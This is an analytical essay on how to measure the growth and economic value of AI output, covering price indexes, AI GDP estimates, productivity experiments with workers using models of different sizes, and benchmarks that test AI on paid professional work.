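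The inference prices come from Demirer and colleagues, who collected them from the marketplace OpenRouter. They sorted the models into tiers by their score on an intelligence index and recorded the lowest price per million tokens in each tier each week. Prices fell in all tiers and for different types of model, which fits the view that better methods let small models match the large models of a year or two before.

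Korinek and McKelvey combine these prices into one index by averaging each month's price changes across tiers and multiplying the monthly averages together. The index falls by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold, which is a drop of about a quarter every month.

A new tier enters the index only in the month after its first model goes on sale, because there is no earlier price to compare with. The index therefore records later price cuts for a new level of capability but not the gain from first being able to buy it. Korinek and McKelvey cite as a precedent the economist Jerry Hausman's calculation that American statisticians overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones.

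Models also use more tokens than they used to. Responses to benchmark questions have grown about 2.2-fold a year, so a user needs more of the cheaper tokens to get an answer. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens at $35 per million, which comes to 3.5 cents. A year later it takes 2,200 tokens at $1 per million, or 0.22 cents. The price per token has fallen 35-fold, but the price per answer has fallen only 16-fold:

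35 / 2.2 ≈ 16

The inference deflator falls 16-fold a year, or about 94 percent. Korinek and McKelvey note that statistical agencies treat quality-adjusted price declines of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers, even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors.

The correction for length is rough. OpenRouter's lowest prices are for prompt tokens, the text a user sends, whereas longer answers raise the number of tokens the model writes. Combining these prices with answer lengths assumes that both kinds of token got cheaper at the same pace, and that answers lengthened as much on the cheapest models as on average.

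For training, Korinek and McKelvey use Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two thirds a year.

### Output growth in 2024 and 2025

Inference spending grew about 2.45-fold in 2024, and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so

2.45 × 16 ≈ 39

Quality-adjusted inference output therefore grew about 39-fold in a year. Over both years the estimates are:

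| Growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 145% | 142% |
| Physical compute | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted output, total | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The estimate of 24-fold growth in total output is the average of the growth factors for inference (about 39) and training (about 9), weighted equally because compute is assumed to be split equally between them. If only 40 percent of compute had gone to inference in 2025, output would have grown about 21-fold. The averaging method matters more. A simple average is heavily influenced by the faster-growing part, while a geometric mean of the same two factors is about 18.5. With any split or average, growth would be at least the 9-fold growth of training, which is still far above the growth of physical compute.

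### What the comparison with compute measures

Physical compute grew 3.14-fold in 2025 and quality-adjusted inference grew 38.5-fold, so the elasticity of inference with respect to compute is ln 38.5 / ln 3.14, or about 3.2. If quality-adjusted inference were a measure of value, value would have grown much faster than compute.

The calculation behind it allows a much simpler reading. Both series start from the same spending:

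growth of AI output = growth of spending × factor by which the price of AI output fell

growth of compute = growth of spending × factor by which the price of compute fell

Dividing the first line by the second cancels out spending, so output grows faster than compute whenever the price of AI at a fixed quality falls faster than the price of compute. In 2025, the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.3 and the price of AI output fell by a factor of 16, so the growth factor for output was about 12 times that for compute.

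These estimates don't depend on what users did with the output, so they would have been the same if half of the chips had spent the year on work that nobody wanted. The growth in quality-adjusted training output, about 8.8-fold, is the growth of physical compute multiplied by a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 2.8-fold. That product is an estimate of effective compute, so quality-adjusted training output can't lag behind effective compute.

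One advantage of estimating AI output from compute instead of revenue is that the estimate includes free use, since the chips that serve free users draw as much power as any others. This is a sensible choice for Korinek and McKelvey's purpose, which was to measure the size and growth of AI production. But the measure can show value falling behind compute only if the price of AI falls very slowly.

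One could instead apply the deflator to actual sales. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.6-fold during 2025. Multiplying that by 16 to adjust for falling prices would give a 74-fold rise in quality-adjusted sales. This calculation at least starts with what customers chose to pay, but most of the result still comes from the price index.

### How fast prices have fallen

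Estimates of the price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* cites work in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. The variation comes partly from the choice of test and partly from how researchers define the price.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a result close to Korinek and McKelvey's. The underlying research, from Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In an extreme case, a 75 percent score on a set of hard science questions cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model less than 18 months later. Because these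 costs are per question, they already account for the number of tokens.

How fast prices fell depended on how long a level of performance had been available. When a level was new, its price fell 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate was 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. If so, part of the early fall came from shrinking profit margins rather than gains in efficiency.

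Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from costs but deflate it with prices, so they have to assume that margins stayed about the same. If sellers charged twice their costs at the start of a year and 1.5 times their costs at the end, a 16-fold fall in price would reflect only a 12-fold fall in cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised a related worry that investors subsidise the falling prices by covering AI companies' losses.

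Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices to a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks, then used a regression to compare prices across months at equal capability, which economists call a hedonic index. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. An index that only followed the price of each model fell by about 7 percent a year, because sellers rarely cut the prices of models already on sale. Nearly all of the decline came from sellers releasing new, more capable models at similar prices.

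The gap between 40 and 94 percent probably exists mainly because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other two follow the cheapest. Suppose two equally capable models cost $10 and $1, and a third arrives at 10 cents. The lowest price falls by 90 percent and the geometric mean by 68 percent, while a customer who stays with the $10 model pays the same as before. Following the cheapest model is therefore right for buyers who always switch, but the wide price gaps between models with similar scores suggest that many don't.

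The data also cover different periods. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which is after Korinek and McKelvey's data end.

Zhu's estimate has its own weaknesses. It uses list prices, which omit discounts, and its capability scale is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs consistent with models having trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it eliminated about half or more of the estimated price decline under two of Zhu's three methods for handling measurement error. Benchmarks that rank models the same way can still disagree about the size of the gaps between them, and a deflator depends on those gaps.

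The table applies each index to the 2.42-fold growth in inference spending in 2025 and compares the result with the 3.14-fold growth in physical compute.

| Price index | Annual fall in price | Growth of inference output | Elasticity with respect to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | none | 2.4-fold | 0.77 |
| Zhu, following individual models | 7% | 2.6-fold | 0.83 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 40% | 4.0-fold | 1.2 |
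| Roodman and Bye | 92% | 31-fold | 3.0 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold | 3.2 |

The break-even point is a price decline of about 23 percent a year, the rate at which compute got cheaper. Zhu's central estimate is higher, but the interval runs from well below 23 percent to well above it, giving elasticities between about 0.9 and 1.6.

Longer answers could reverse the result. Zhu's 40 percent price drop is per token, and if a typical answer also took 2.2 times as many tokens, the price per answer would have risen by about a third. Inference output would then have grown only 1.8-fold, an elasticity of about 0.5. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. That attempt applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in the Epoch AI data. It therefore doesn't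 contradict the 13-fold figure, but it remains unclear how much cheaper a completed task has become for buyers who don't use the cheapest model.

### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure they call AI GDP. They imagine all AI data centres and laboratories on one island with its own economy. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services, and invests in new models. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Chips cancel out because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports.

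For 2025 the calculation is:

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Training compute, counted as investment in models | 109.6 |
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour to build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

AI GDP grew about 145 percent, from $42 billion in 2023 to $102 billion in 2024. In 2025 it was roughly as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines.

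Korinek and McKelvey estimate the value of AI services by assuming that they bring in 1.5 times the cost of their inference compute, a ratio taken from data on AI companies' profit margins. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $17.6 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of the $164 billion. Some of the difference is other companies' sales, and some is use that earns no AI revenue, such as free chat. But the gap also means that the value given to most AI services in AI GDP is based on their cost and an assumed markup, not on recorded sales.

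Adjusted for prices, AI GDP grew about 27-fold a year. It grew faster than output because the imports that Korinek and McKelvey subtract, such as electricity, grew more slowly. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, more than the whole American economy produced in 2023. The method yields this figure correctly, but it isn't an amount of value, because people would have bought far less AI at 2023 prices.

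The same difficulty affects Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for the effect on American growth. Most AI output is an intermediate input, which other firms use to make their own products. The upper bound assumes that the whole quality gain in AI passes through to those final products, in which case real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025.

AI GDP was about 0.15 percent of the economy in 2023. By a rough calculation, 27-fold growth in that share would add almost 4 percent to GDP at 2023 prices, but only about 0.3 percent at 2024 prices, when AI of the same quality cost far less. The standard index takes a geometric mean of the two results, which comes to about 2 percent. The choice of year usually matters little, because few prices change so much in one year.

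Korinek and McKelvey don't believe the true effect was near this bound, and they do not claim that AI mismeasurement is now large enough to materially change headline growth figures.

### Better output and more valuable output

Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, objected that a quality adjustment describes what producers make, not what buyers think of it. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to a point and much less beyond it, so a 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted output doesn't mean value to users rose by 2,000 percent.

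Suppose an answer costs 16 cents and a user buys 100 a month, each worth 50 cents to them. The user spends $16 on answers worth $50. A year later the price is 1 cent, and the user still spends $16 a month but gets 1,600 answers. The original 100 are still worth $50, and the other 1,500 are small conveniences worth 3 cents each, or $45 in total. Quality-adjusted output has grown 16-fold, while value has not quite doubled. The extra answers are worth buying at 1 cent each, but would not have been at 16 cents.

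Even if the objection is right, value may still have kept pace with compute. With output up 38.5-fold and compute up 3.14-fold, that would require each 1 percent of extra output to add about 0.31 percent to value. In the example above, each 1 percent added only about 0.23 percent, so value grew more slowly than compute. With Zhu's slower price decline, each 1 percent would have to add about 0.82 percent. The objection is therefore most damaging if quality-adjusted prices have fallen slowly. Nobody has measured how value responds to this kind of output.

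Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this in advance. They call the gap between benchmark scores and economic value "real and important" and say their figures capture the potential for rapid impact. They add that people waste some of the gain by using powerful models for simple tasks. They argue that growth would still be extraordinary even if the adjustment somewhat overstated the improvement. That seems right about production, but Taylor's point would hold even if the adjustment measured quality perfectly.

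Korinek and McKelvey's other argument, about the future, draws on the history of semiconductors. For decades, chips improved enormously while their share of GDP stayed modest, because prices fell almost as fast as output rose. In their view, this happened because people were the bottleneck. Better chips made workers more productive, but only within the limits of what those workers could do.

AI might remove the bottleneck by replacing labour. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a human wage rather than with last year's model, and the price might fall more slowly. More output would translate more directly into value. This account is reasonable, but it also implies that the growth rates for 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about how much value AI produced in those years.

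### The capacity to run agents

Compute may need a quality adjustment too. Korinek and McKelvey note that counting operations probably understates the improvement in chips, since newer ones also have more memory and faster connections. This matters most for AI agents, because the chips must repeatedly read the model's weights and a long record of the agent's work from memory as it writes. A chip that calculates twice as fast but reads memory at the old speed may run an agent hardly any faster.

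Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, each unit of raw capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

If the same had been true in 2025, the compute in Korinek and McKelvey's estimates would have grown about 5.6-fold for this purpose instead of 3.1-fold. The elasticity of inference output would fall from 3.2 to about 2.1 with their deflator. With Zhu's deflator it would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, so output would no longer keep pace with compute. These numbers are only illustrations, because Li's figure is for a later year and for one kind of work. They suggest that with a moderate price index, the result can depend on how one measures the chips.

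Li has also estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Working without a break, these agents would supply as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On cheaper models, the number of agents could approach 2 billion. It is unclear whether there will be demand for so many, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

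If demand exceeds capacity, some prices could rise while others fall. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models, and that everyday users would move to smaller models that keep improving. A price index based on the cheapest model in each tier could keep falling during the shortage, even as buyers with the most valuable work paid more.

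## Experiments that vary the model a worker uses

Experiments can measure how much a better model helps the person using it, which price indexes leave out. Researchers give some workers a small model and others a large one, set them the same task, and compare the results. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two such experiments. In both, people worked only slightly faster when their model had ten times the training compute. The elasticity of their speed with respect to compute was between about 0.03 and 0.06. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, grew almost as fast as its compute. Both findings can be true because total value also depends on how many people use AI, how many tasks they use it for, and how much of each job they hand over.

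### Consultants, data analysts and managers

For the December 2025 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali preregistered the experiment and recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the research platform Prolific. Applicants needed a salary above $40,000 and at least a year's experience, and about 90 percent failed the screening. Nearly half of the participants had worked in their field for five years or more.

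Each participant did one of three tasks written for their profession. For example, consultants had to advise a textile company on expanding into Greece, using two long reports from the International Monetary Fund. Data analysts had to judge whether a new checkout page increased grocery sales, and managers chose between three steel suppliers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

Merali randomly assigned participants to one of 13 language models or to no AI. After a practice attempt, those assigned a model used it as a text chatbot on a website that recorded their use. A submission earned $15 if it met a minimum standard, and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7. Participants could therefore earn more per minute by working faster or better.

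### The gain from having any AI

Merali reports that access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, from $0.69 to $1.24. With bonuses included, earnings per minute rose by 146 percent. Grades rose by 0.6 points.

Both percentages depend on an unusual baseline of $0.69, which is the regression's estimate for an unassisted worker on one reference task. The average in the group without AI was $0.98. The unadjusted averages imply a rise of about 50 percent in base earnings per minute and 71 percent with bonuses. These gains are still large, but the 81 percent figure is also an input to Merali's projection for the American economy.

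The average time per task fell by only 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls if a few people become very fast. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, so each earns $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 46. Their average time falls by 7 percent, but their average earnings per minute rise by 83 percent.

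The gain also depended on the kind of task. Merali calls a task agentic if it takes several steps with outside tools, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet. AI raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on non-agentic tasks, which were mainly analytical, but by only $0.18 on agentic ones, a gain not clearly different from zero. The chatbots couldn't use the tools, so participants had to do those steps by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence about the coding agents that drove revenue in 2026.

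### The gain from a newer or larger model

Merali measured progress across the 13 models in two ways, the first of which was release date. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8 percent fall in task time, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 percent.

The second was training compute. Among people who had AI, a model trained with ten times the compute went with about 6 percent less time. The regression coefficient is −0.0608, which is the change in the natural logarithm of time for each tenfold increase. Speed is the inverse of time, so

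elasticity of speed = 0.0608 / ln 10 ≈ 0.026

Doubling the training compute would make a worker about 1.8 percent faster. If compute grows 5-fold a year, as it has for leading language models, the extra compute would make workers about 4 percent faster each year.

The compute estimate is imprecise. Its p-value is about 0.31, so an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 31 percent of the time even if compute made no difference. The 95 percent interval for the elasticity runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. This regression included only 316 people with AI, about 24 per model, and people differ widely in how long they spend on a report. Consultants were a little slower with larger models, although that result could easily be due to chance.

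The experiment shows that speed on these tasks grew much more slowly than compute, since even the top of the interval is far below 1. It can't establish that larger models make people faster at all.

### Compute and algorithms

Merali also estimated how much of the yearly gain came from compute. The calculation has three steps:

1. Time fell by 0.0069 log points for each month of later release, or 0.083 a year.
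2. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year over the period. That is 0.785 of a tenfold increase, so compute accounts for 0.785 × 0.0608 ≈ 0.048 a year.
3. The remaining 0.035 is the residual, which Merali attributes to algorithmic progress.

The paper's headline split is 56 percent for compute and 44 percent for algorithms, but the rounded figures give 58 and 42, which appear in its closing discussion.

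That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the second step. Over the 95 percent interval for the compute estimate, compute's contribution ranges from −0.04 to 0.14 a year, so it could have contributed nothing or more than the entire gain.

The two regressions also cover different people. The compute regression includes only people who had AI, while the release-date regression also includes people without it and treats them as if they had used a model released in November 2022. The yearly trend therefore mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having any model. Suppose every model cut task time by 14 percent, regardless of its release date, and the models came out an average of 20 months after November 2022. A line from the average task time without AI to the average with AI would still fall by nearly 9 percent a year.

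Subtracting one result from the other leaves some of that benefit in the residual, where it is counted as algorithmic progress. A better test would compare only people with AI and include compute and release date in the same regression. Even then, 13 models would be too few to separate their effects precisely, because newer models usually have more compute.

The difference between kinds of task is not robust either. The time taken fell by 10.7 percent a year on analytical tasks and 4.8 percent on agentic ones, and Merali presents these as two distinct scaling laws. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds and familiarity with AI, the rates are 10.5 and 9.6 percent.

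### Better models but no better reports

In Merali's experiment, the experts also graded the quality of answers that the models had produced alone on the analytical tasks. These grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.52.

People working with AI scored about 4.3 on average, whichever model they used. The estimated change per tenfold increase in compute was −0.03 points, with a 95 percent interval of about −0.33 to 0.27, which rules out a rise as steep as the rise in the models' own scores. People improved on a weak model's draft, but with the strongest model they handed in worse work than it could produce alone.

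In Merali's reading, people limit what the models can contribute. People can improve a draft that is slightly better than their own work, but they make an excellent one worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Merali also suggests that people settle for a fixed standard instead of getting the most from the tool.

The second suggestion fits the pay scheme poorly. The average score of 4.3 was just below the 5 needed for the bonus, so anyone who turned an answer that would have scored 6 into one that scored 4 lost $15. It seems more likely that people couldn't tell how good the model's answer was, or never got a good answer from it. Someone who pastes half the instructions into a chatbot will get a worse answer than the model gives when it has the full task. The text-only website also made it harder to give a model a report of more than a hundred pages.

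The tasks were short, and the participants were working for strangers. An employee who uses the same model every day has months to learn when to leave its output alone, and a manager may complain when they don't. The result may therefore be weaker in ordinary jobs.

If the pattern holds there, a company could gain more by removing the human editor than by buying that editor a larger model. Extra compute would then add little value until companies trusted the models to finish the work.

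### The earlier translation experiment

Merali's first experiment, in the 2024 version of *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gives more precise results for a narrower job. In it, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, with one of 13 models or none. Each translated a first passage unaided and then five more, so the analysis of compute covers 1,392 passages instead of 316 submissions. Translators earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each translation graded 6 or higher out of 7.

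A passage took about ten minutes without AI and just under seven with it. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3 percent less time and 16.1 percent higher earnings per minute.

| Experiment and measure | Change with 10 times the compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Translators, time per passage | 12.3% less | 0.06 |
| Translators, time per passage, in logarithms | 9% less | 0.04 |
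| Translators, earnings per minute | 16.1% more | 0.06 |
| Consultants, analysts and managers, time per task | 6% less | 0.026 |

The second row uses the same passages as the first but measures proportional changes in time, so very slow translators have less influence.

The translators' grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7 for each tenfold increase in compute, so people don't always cancel out the improvement in a model. Perhaps translators can judge a sentence more easily than consultants can judge a strategy memo, or they changed less of what the model wrote.

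Ten times the compute cut translation time by 21 percent for the half of translators who had been slower on the unaided passage, and by 5 percent for the faster half. If firms already give translation to their fastest people, the average time saving overstates what those firms would gain from a larger model.

### Agents on longer work

More recent experiments use agents and longer tasks, and the gains look much larger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

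The two experiments don't measure the same relationship. A 1.8-fold gain in speed would take about seven years at the yearly pace in Merali's second experiment. Compute alone would have to grow more than a billion-fold to produce the same gain at an elasticity of 0.026.

One reason is that a script's running time, unlike a memo on steel suppliers, gives an agent a clear score to improve, so it can try many changes and keep those that help. The pilot also counted only human time, so a model could do better on this measure by doing more between instructions, which would use more inference compute.

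Measuring the time to a fixed result can also exaggerate the difference in what people finally produce. Suppose a worker using the older model cuts a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 after eight hours, and most of the easy improvements are gone by then. A worker using the newer model gets it to 40 minutes in 4.4 hours but ends at 36. The second worker reached 40 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but the final script takes only 10 percent less time to run. A pilot with one task also can't show how large the speed-up would be on others.

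*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and about 680,000 chats. In one group, an agent handled the eligible chats while workers supervised, and in the other, workers handled every chat themselves. This design can measure the gain from changing a worker's role, which Merali's couldn't. To estimate an elasticity, though, a company would have to repeat the trial with weaker and stronger agents.

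### Repeated studies of software developers

Software developers are the most studied group, but the studies don't form a consistent series. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) lists two early results for GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a developer types. One experiment, in which developers built a simple web server, found a 55.8 percent gain in productivity. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found 26 percent more completed tasks.

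METR found the opposite in early 2025. It let 16 experienced developers choose tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Models had improved since the Copilot experiments, but METR's developers knew their code extremely well, and AI helps less with familiar code.

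METR (2026) repeated the study with newer tools to see how the effect was changing. The second round began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, but the intervals for both estimates include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent over the whole sample and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

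METR advises against taking the change for returning developers at face value, which would mean that their speed with AI relative to their speed without it rose by about 45 percent. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, which are the tasks that would have shown the largest gain.

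METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by refusing. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, and then couldn't say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

As models improve, this method measures the improvement less accurately, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. Giving everyone some AI and varying only the model, as in the November pilot, avoids much of the problem. Researchers would still need to repeat such comparisons across many tasks and several generations of models to estimate a trend.

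### From a faster task to the value of AI

An elasticity of speed also understates how fast AI's own contribution grows, because most of a worker's output doesn't come from AI. In the translation experiment, AI saved about 187 seconds per passage on average, and ten times the compute saved another 51. The time saved therefore grew by about 27 percent, which gives an elasticity of

ln 1.27 / ln 10 ≈ 0.11

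This is about twice the elasticity of speed, but still far below 1.

The difference can be much larger when AI's contribution starts small. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Total value therefore rose 1.5-fold, while the part due to AI rose 3.3-fold, from 0.3 to 1.0 times the value of the work without AI. If training compute grew 5-fold that year, the elasticity is 0.27 for the workers' total output and 0.75 for AI's contribution.

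These answers are impressions, and the calculation is very sensitive to them. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. If the survey answers were too high by the same amount, AI's contribution in 2025 would have been negative and the elasticity would be meaningless.

### More users, more tasks and whole jobs

Total value can be written as

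value of AI = users × AI tasks per user × value added per task

Total value is the value added per task times the number of tasks per user times the number of users, so the elasticities of the three with respect to compute add up. Suppose compute grows 4-fold in a year. At the elasticity of 0.11 from the translation experiment, the value added per task grows about 1.16-fold. If the number of users also doubles and each uses AI for 1.7 times as many tasks, total value grows about 3.9-fold. The elasticity of total value is then about 0.99: 0.11 from value per task, 0.50 from new users and 0.38 from extra tasks. If revenue stays a constant share of value, revenue also grows almost as fast as compute.

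Merali's experiments measure only the last factor. The researcher decides who has AI and sets the tasks, so the experiments can't show how many people would start using AI because a model had improved, or whether participants would take on other tasks. Some of the growth in users and tasks comes from diffusion rather than better models.

The number of tasks can grow very quickly. In a July 2026 note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analysed Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The growth in a person's code output can be split in two:

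growth of code = gain in code per hour × growth in hours spent coding

If people raised the share of their time spent coding from 50 to 70 percent, for instance, they wrote only 5.7 times as much code per hour of coding. An experiment with a fixed coding task would measure that 5.7-fold increase but not the extra time people chose to spend coding.

Kwa's central estimate is that producing eight times as much code increases research output about 2.5-fold. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that their other work got no faster. With these assumptions, a standard production function gives an increase of 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. Kwa's estimate is lower because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may ask for things they barely need, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. If code had become 1.83 times as wordy, the gain would be about 2-fold.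 Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

The METR survey found a similar gap. Workers reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question. Part of the difference probably comes from tasks they would never have done by hand. An experiment with a fixed task list leaves out such tasks, and a count of tasks gives them the same weight as essential work.

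Handing a whole job to an agent can also raise the value added per task far more than using a slightly better chatbot. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and 45 minutes with a chatbot, but only 6 minutes to brief an agent and check its work. The saving grows from 15 minutes to 54, or 3.6-fold. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that agents at the payments company Stripe already produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week with no human-written code. An experiment can measure this saving only if workers use agents, the tasks are long enough, and checking the agent's work is part of the task.

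The time needed to check work can limit how much gets finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 software firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Coding assistants raised the number of lines written by about 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, and agents raised it by 30 percent. Neither significantly increased finished work, and the estimates for agents rule out an increase above 12 percent. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so its results depend on the assumption that the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

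Another study found larger gains, but they also shrank between coding activity and published releases. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent but started only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. App store releases also rose, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

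A firm pays for the tokens its agents use even if nobody downloads the app they build, so extra tasks can account for much of the growth in AI revenue while adding less to what customers receive. To measure the effect on what customers receive, a company could randomly assign different models to whole teams for several months, let the teams choose their own work, and compare what they finish and sell.

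## Tests of AI on paid work

Researchers also have AI models do, on their own, jobs that people normally do for pay, and count how often the result is good enough for a client to accept. On one set of freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent by July 2026. Because the jobs have prices, researchers can convert these scores into dollars, which most benchmarks don't allow. However, test makers usually publish only the share of jobs passed, and none of the tests described here includes a series comparing dollar value with training compute.

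### How the tests choose and grade jobs

OpenAI used national statistics to choose the occupations in its benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of American GDP, then chose 44 occupations in those sectors that consist mostly of computer work and have the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours.

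For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work from a model and a professional, spending over an hour on each comparison. A model succeeds if its work wins or ties. The tasks have no market price, so OpenAI multiplies the hours each task takes a professional by the occupation's median wage, which gives an average of about $390 per task.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses prices that clients actually paid. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, each with the client's brief and the freelancer's finished work. Most involve visual or audio work, such as a product animation or a floor plan. The freelancers reported spending 29 hours on average, and clients paid about $600. Human judges decide whether a model's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic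 value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider projects like these more realistic than tasks that experts devise for a test.

Manus, the best agent at the RLI's launch, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Scale AI found that 45.6 percent of failed submissions fell below a professional standard and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos and empty folders. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 later passed 15.8 percent.

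SWE-Lancer also uses market prices. For this benchmark, Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork in early 2025, worth $1 million in total. In some jobs, the model writes code that must pass automated tests written and checked by engineers. In others, it chooses between freelancers' proposals and must pick the one the original manager chose. The model earns the price of each job it passes. The best model in the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned a little over $400,000.

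Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, focuses its benchmarks on highly paid professions. APEX covers the work of investment bankers, consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. A later version, APEX-Agents, leaves out the doctors and puts the model in a simulated workplace full of irrelevant files. The tasks take an expert about two hours, and an AI grader checks each answer against a list of facts.

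In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone tracking the best models shouldn't choose tasks by share of GDP, because AI affects some fields far more than others and many tasks don't justify the price of a top model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Safety filters block some models from attempting part of the work, which lowers their scores. A measure of value should count a refusal as a failure because the customer gets nothing, even though the refusal may reveal little about the model's ability.

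| Test | Who grades | Top scores |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | 47.6% in the 2025 paper, 74% in February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human judges acting as clients | 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% by July 2026 |
| SWE-Lancer | Automated tests and managers' past choices | About 40% of the money in February 2025 |
| APEX-Agents | An AI model with a list of facts | 30% in February 2026 |
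| GDPx | Varies by field | 12% at the start of November 2026, 19.3% later that month |

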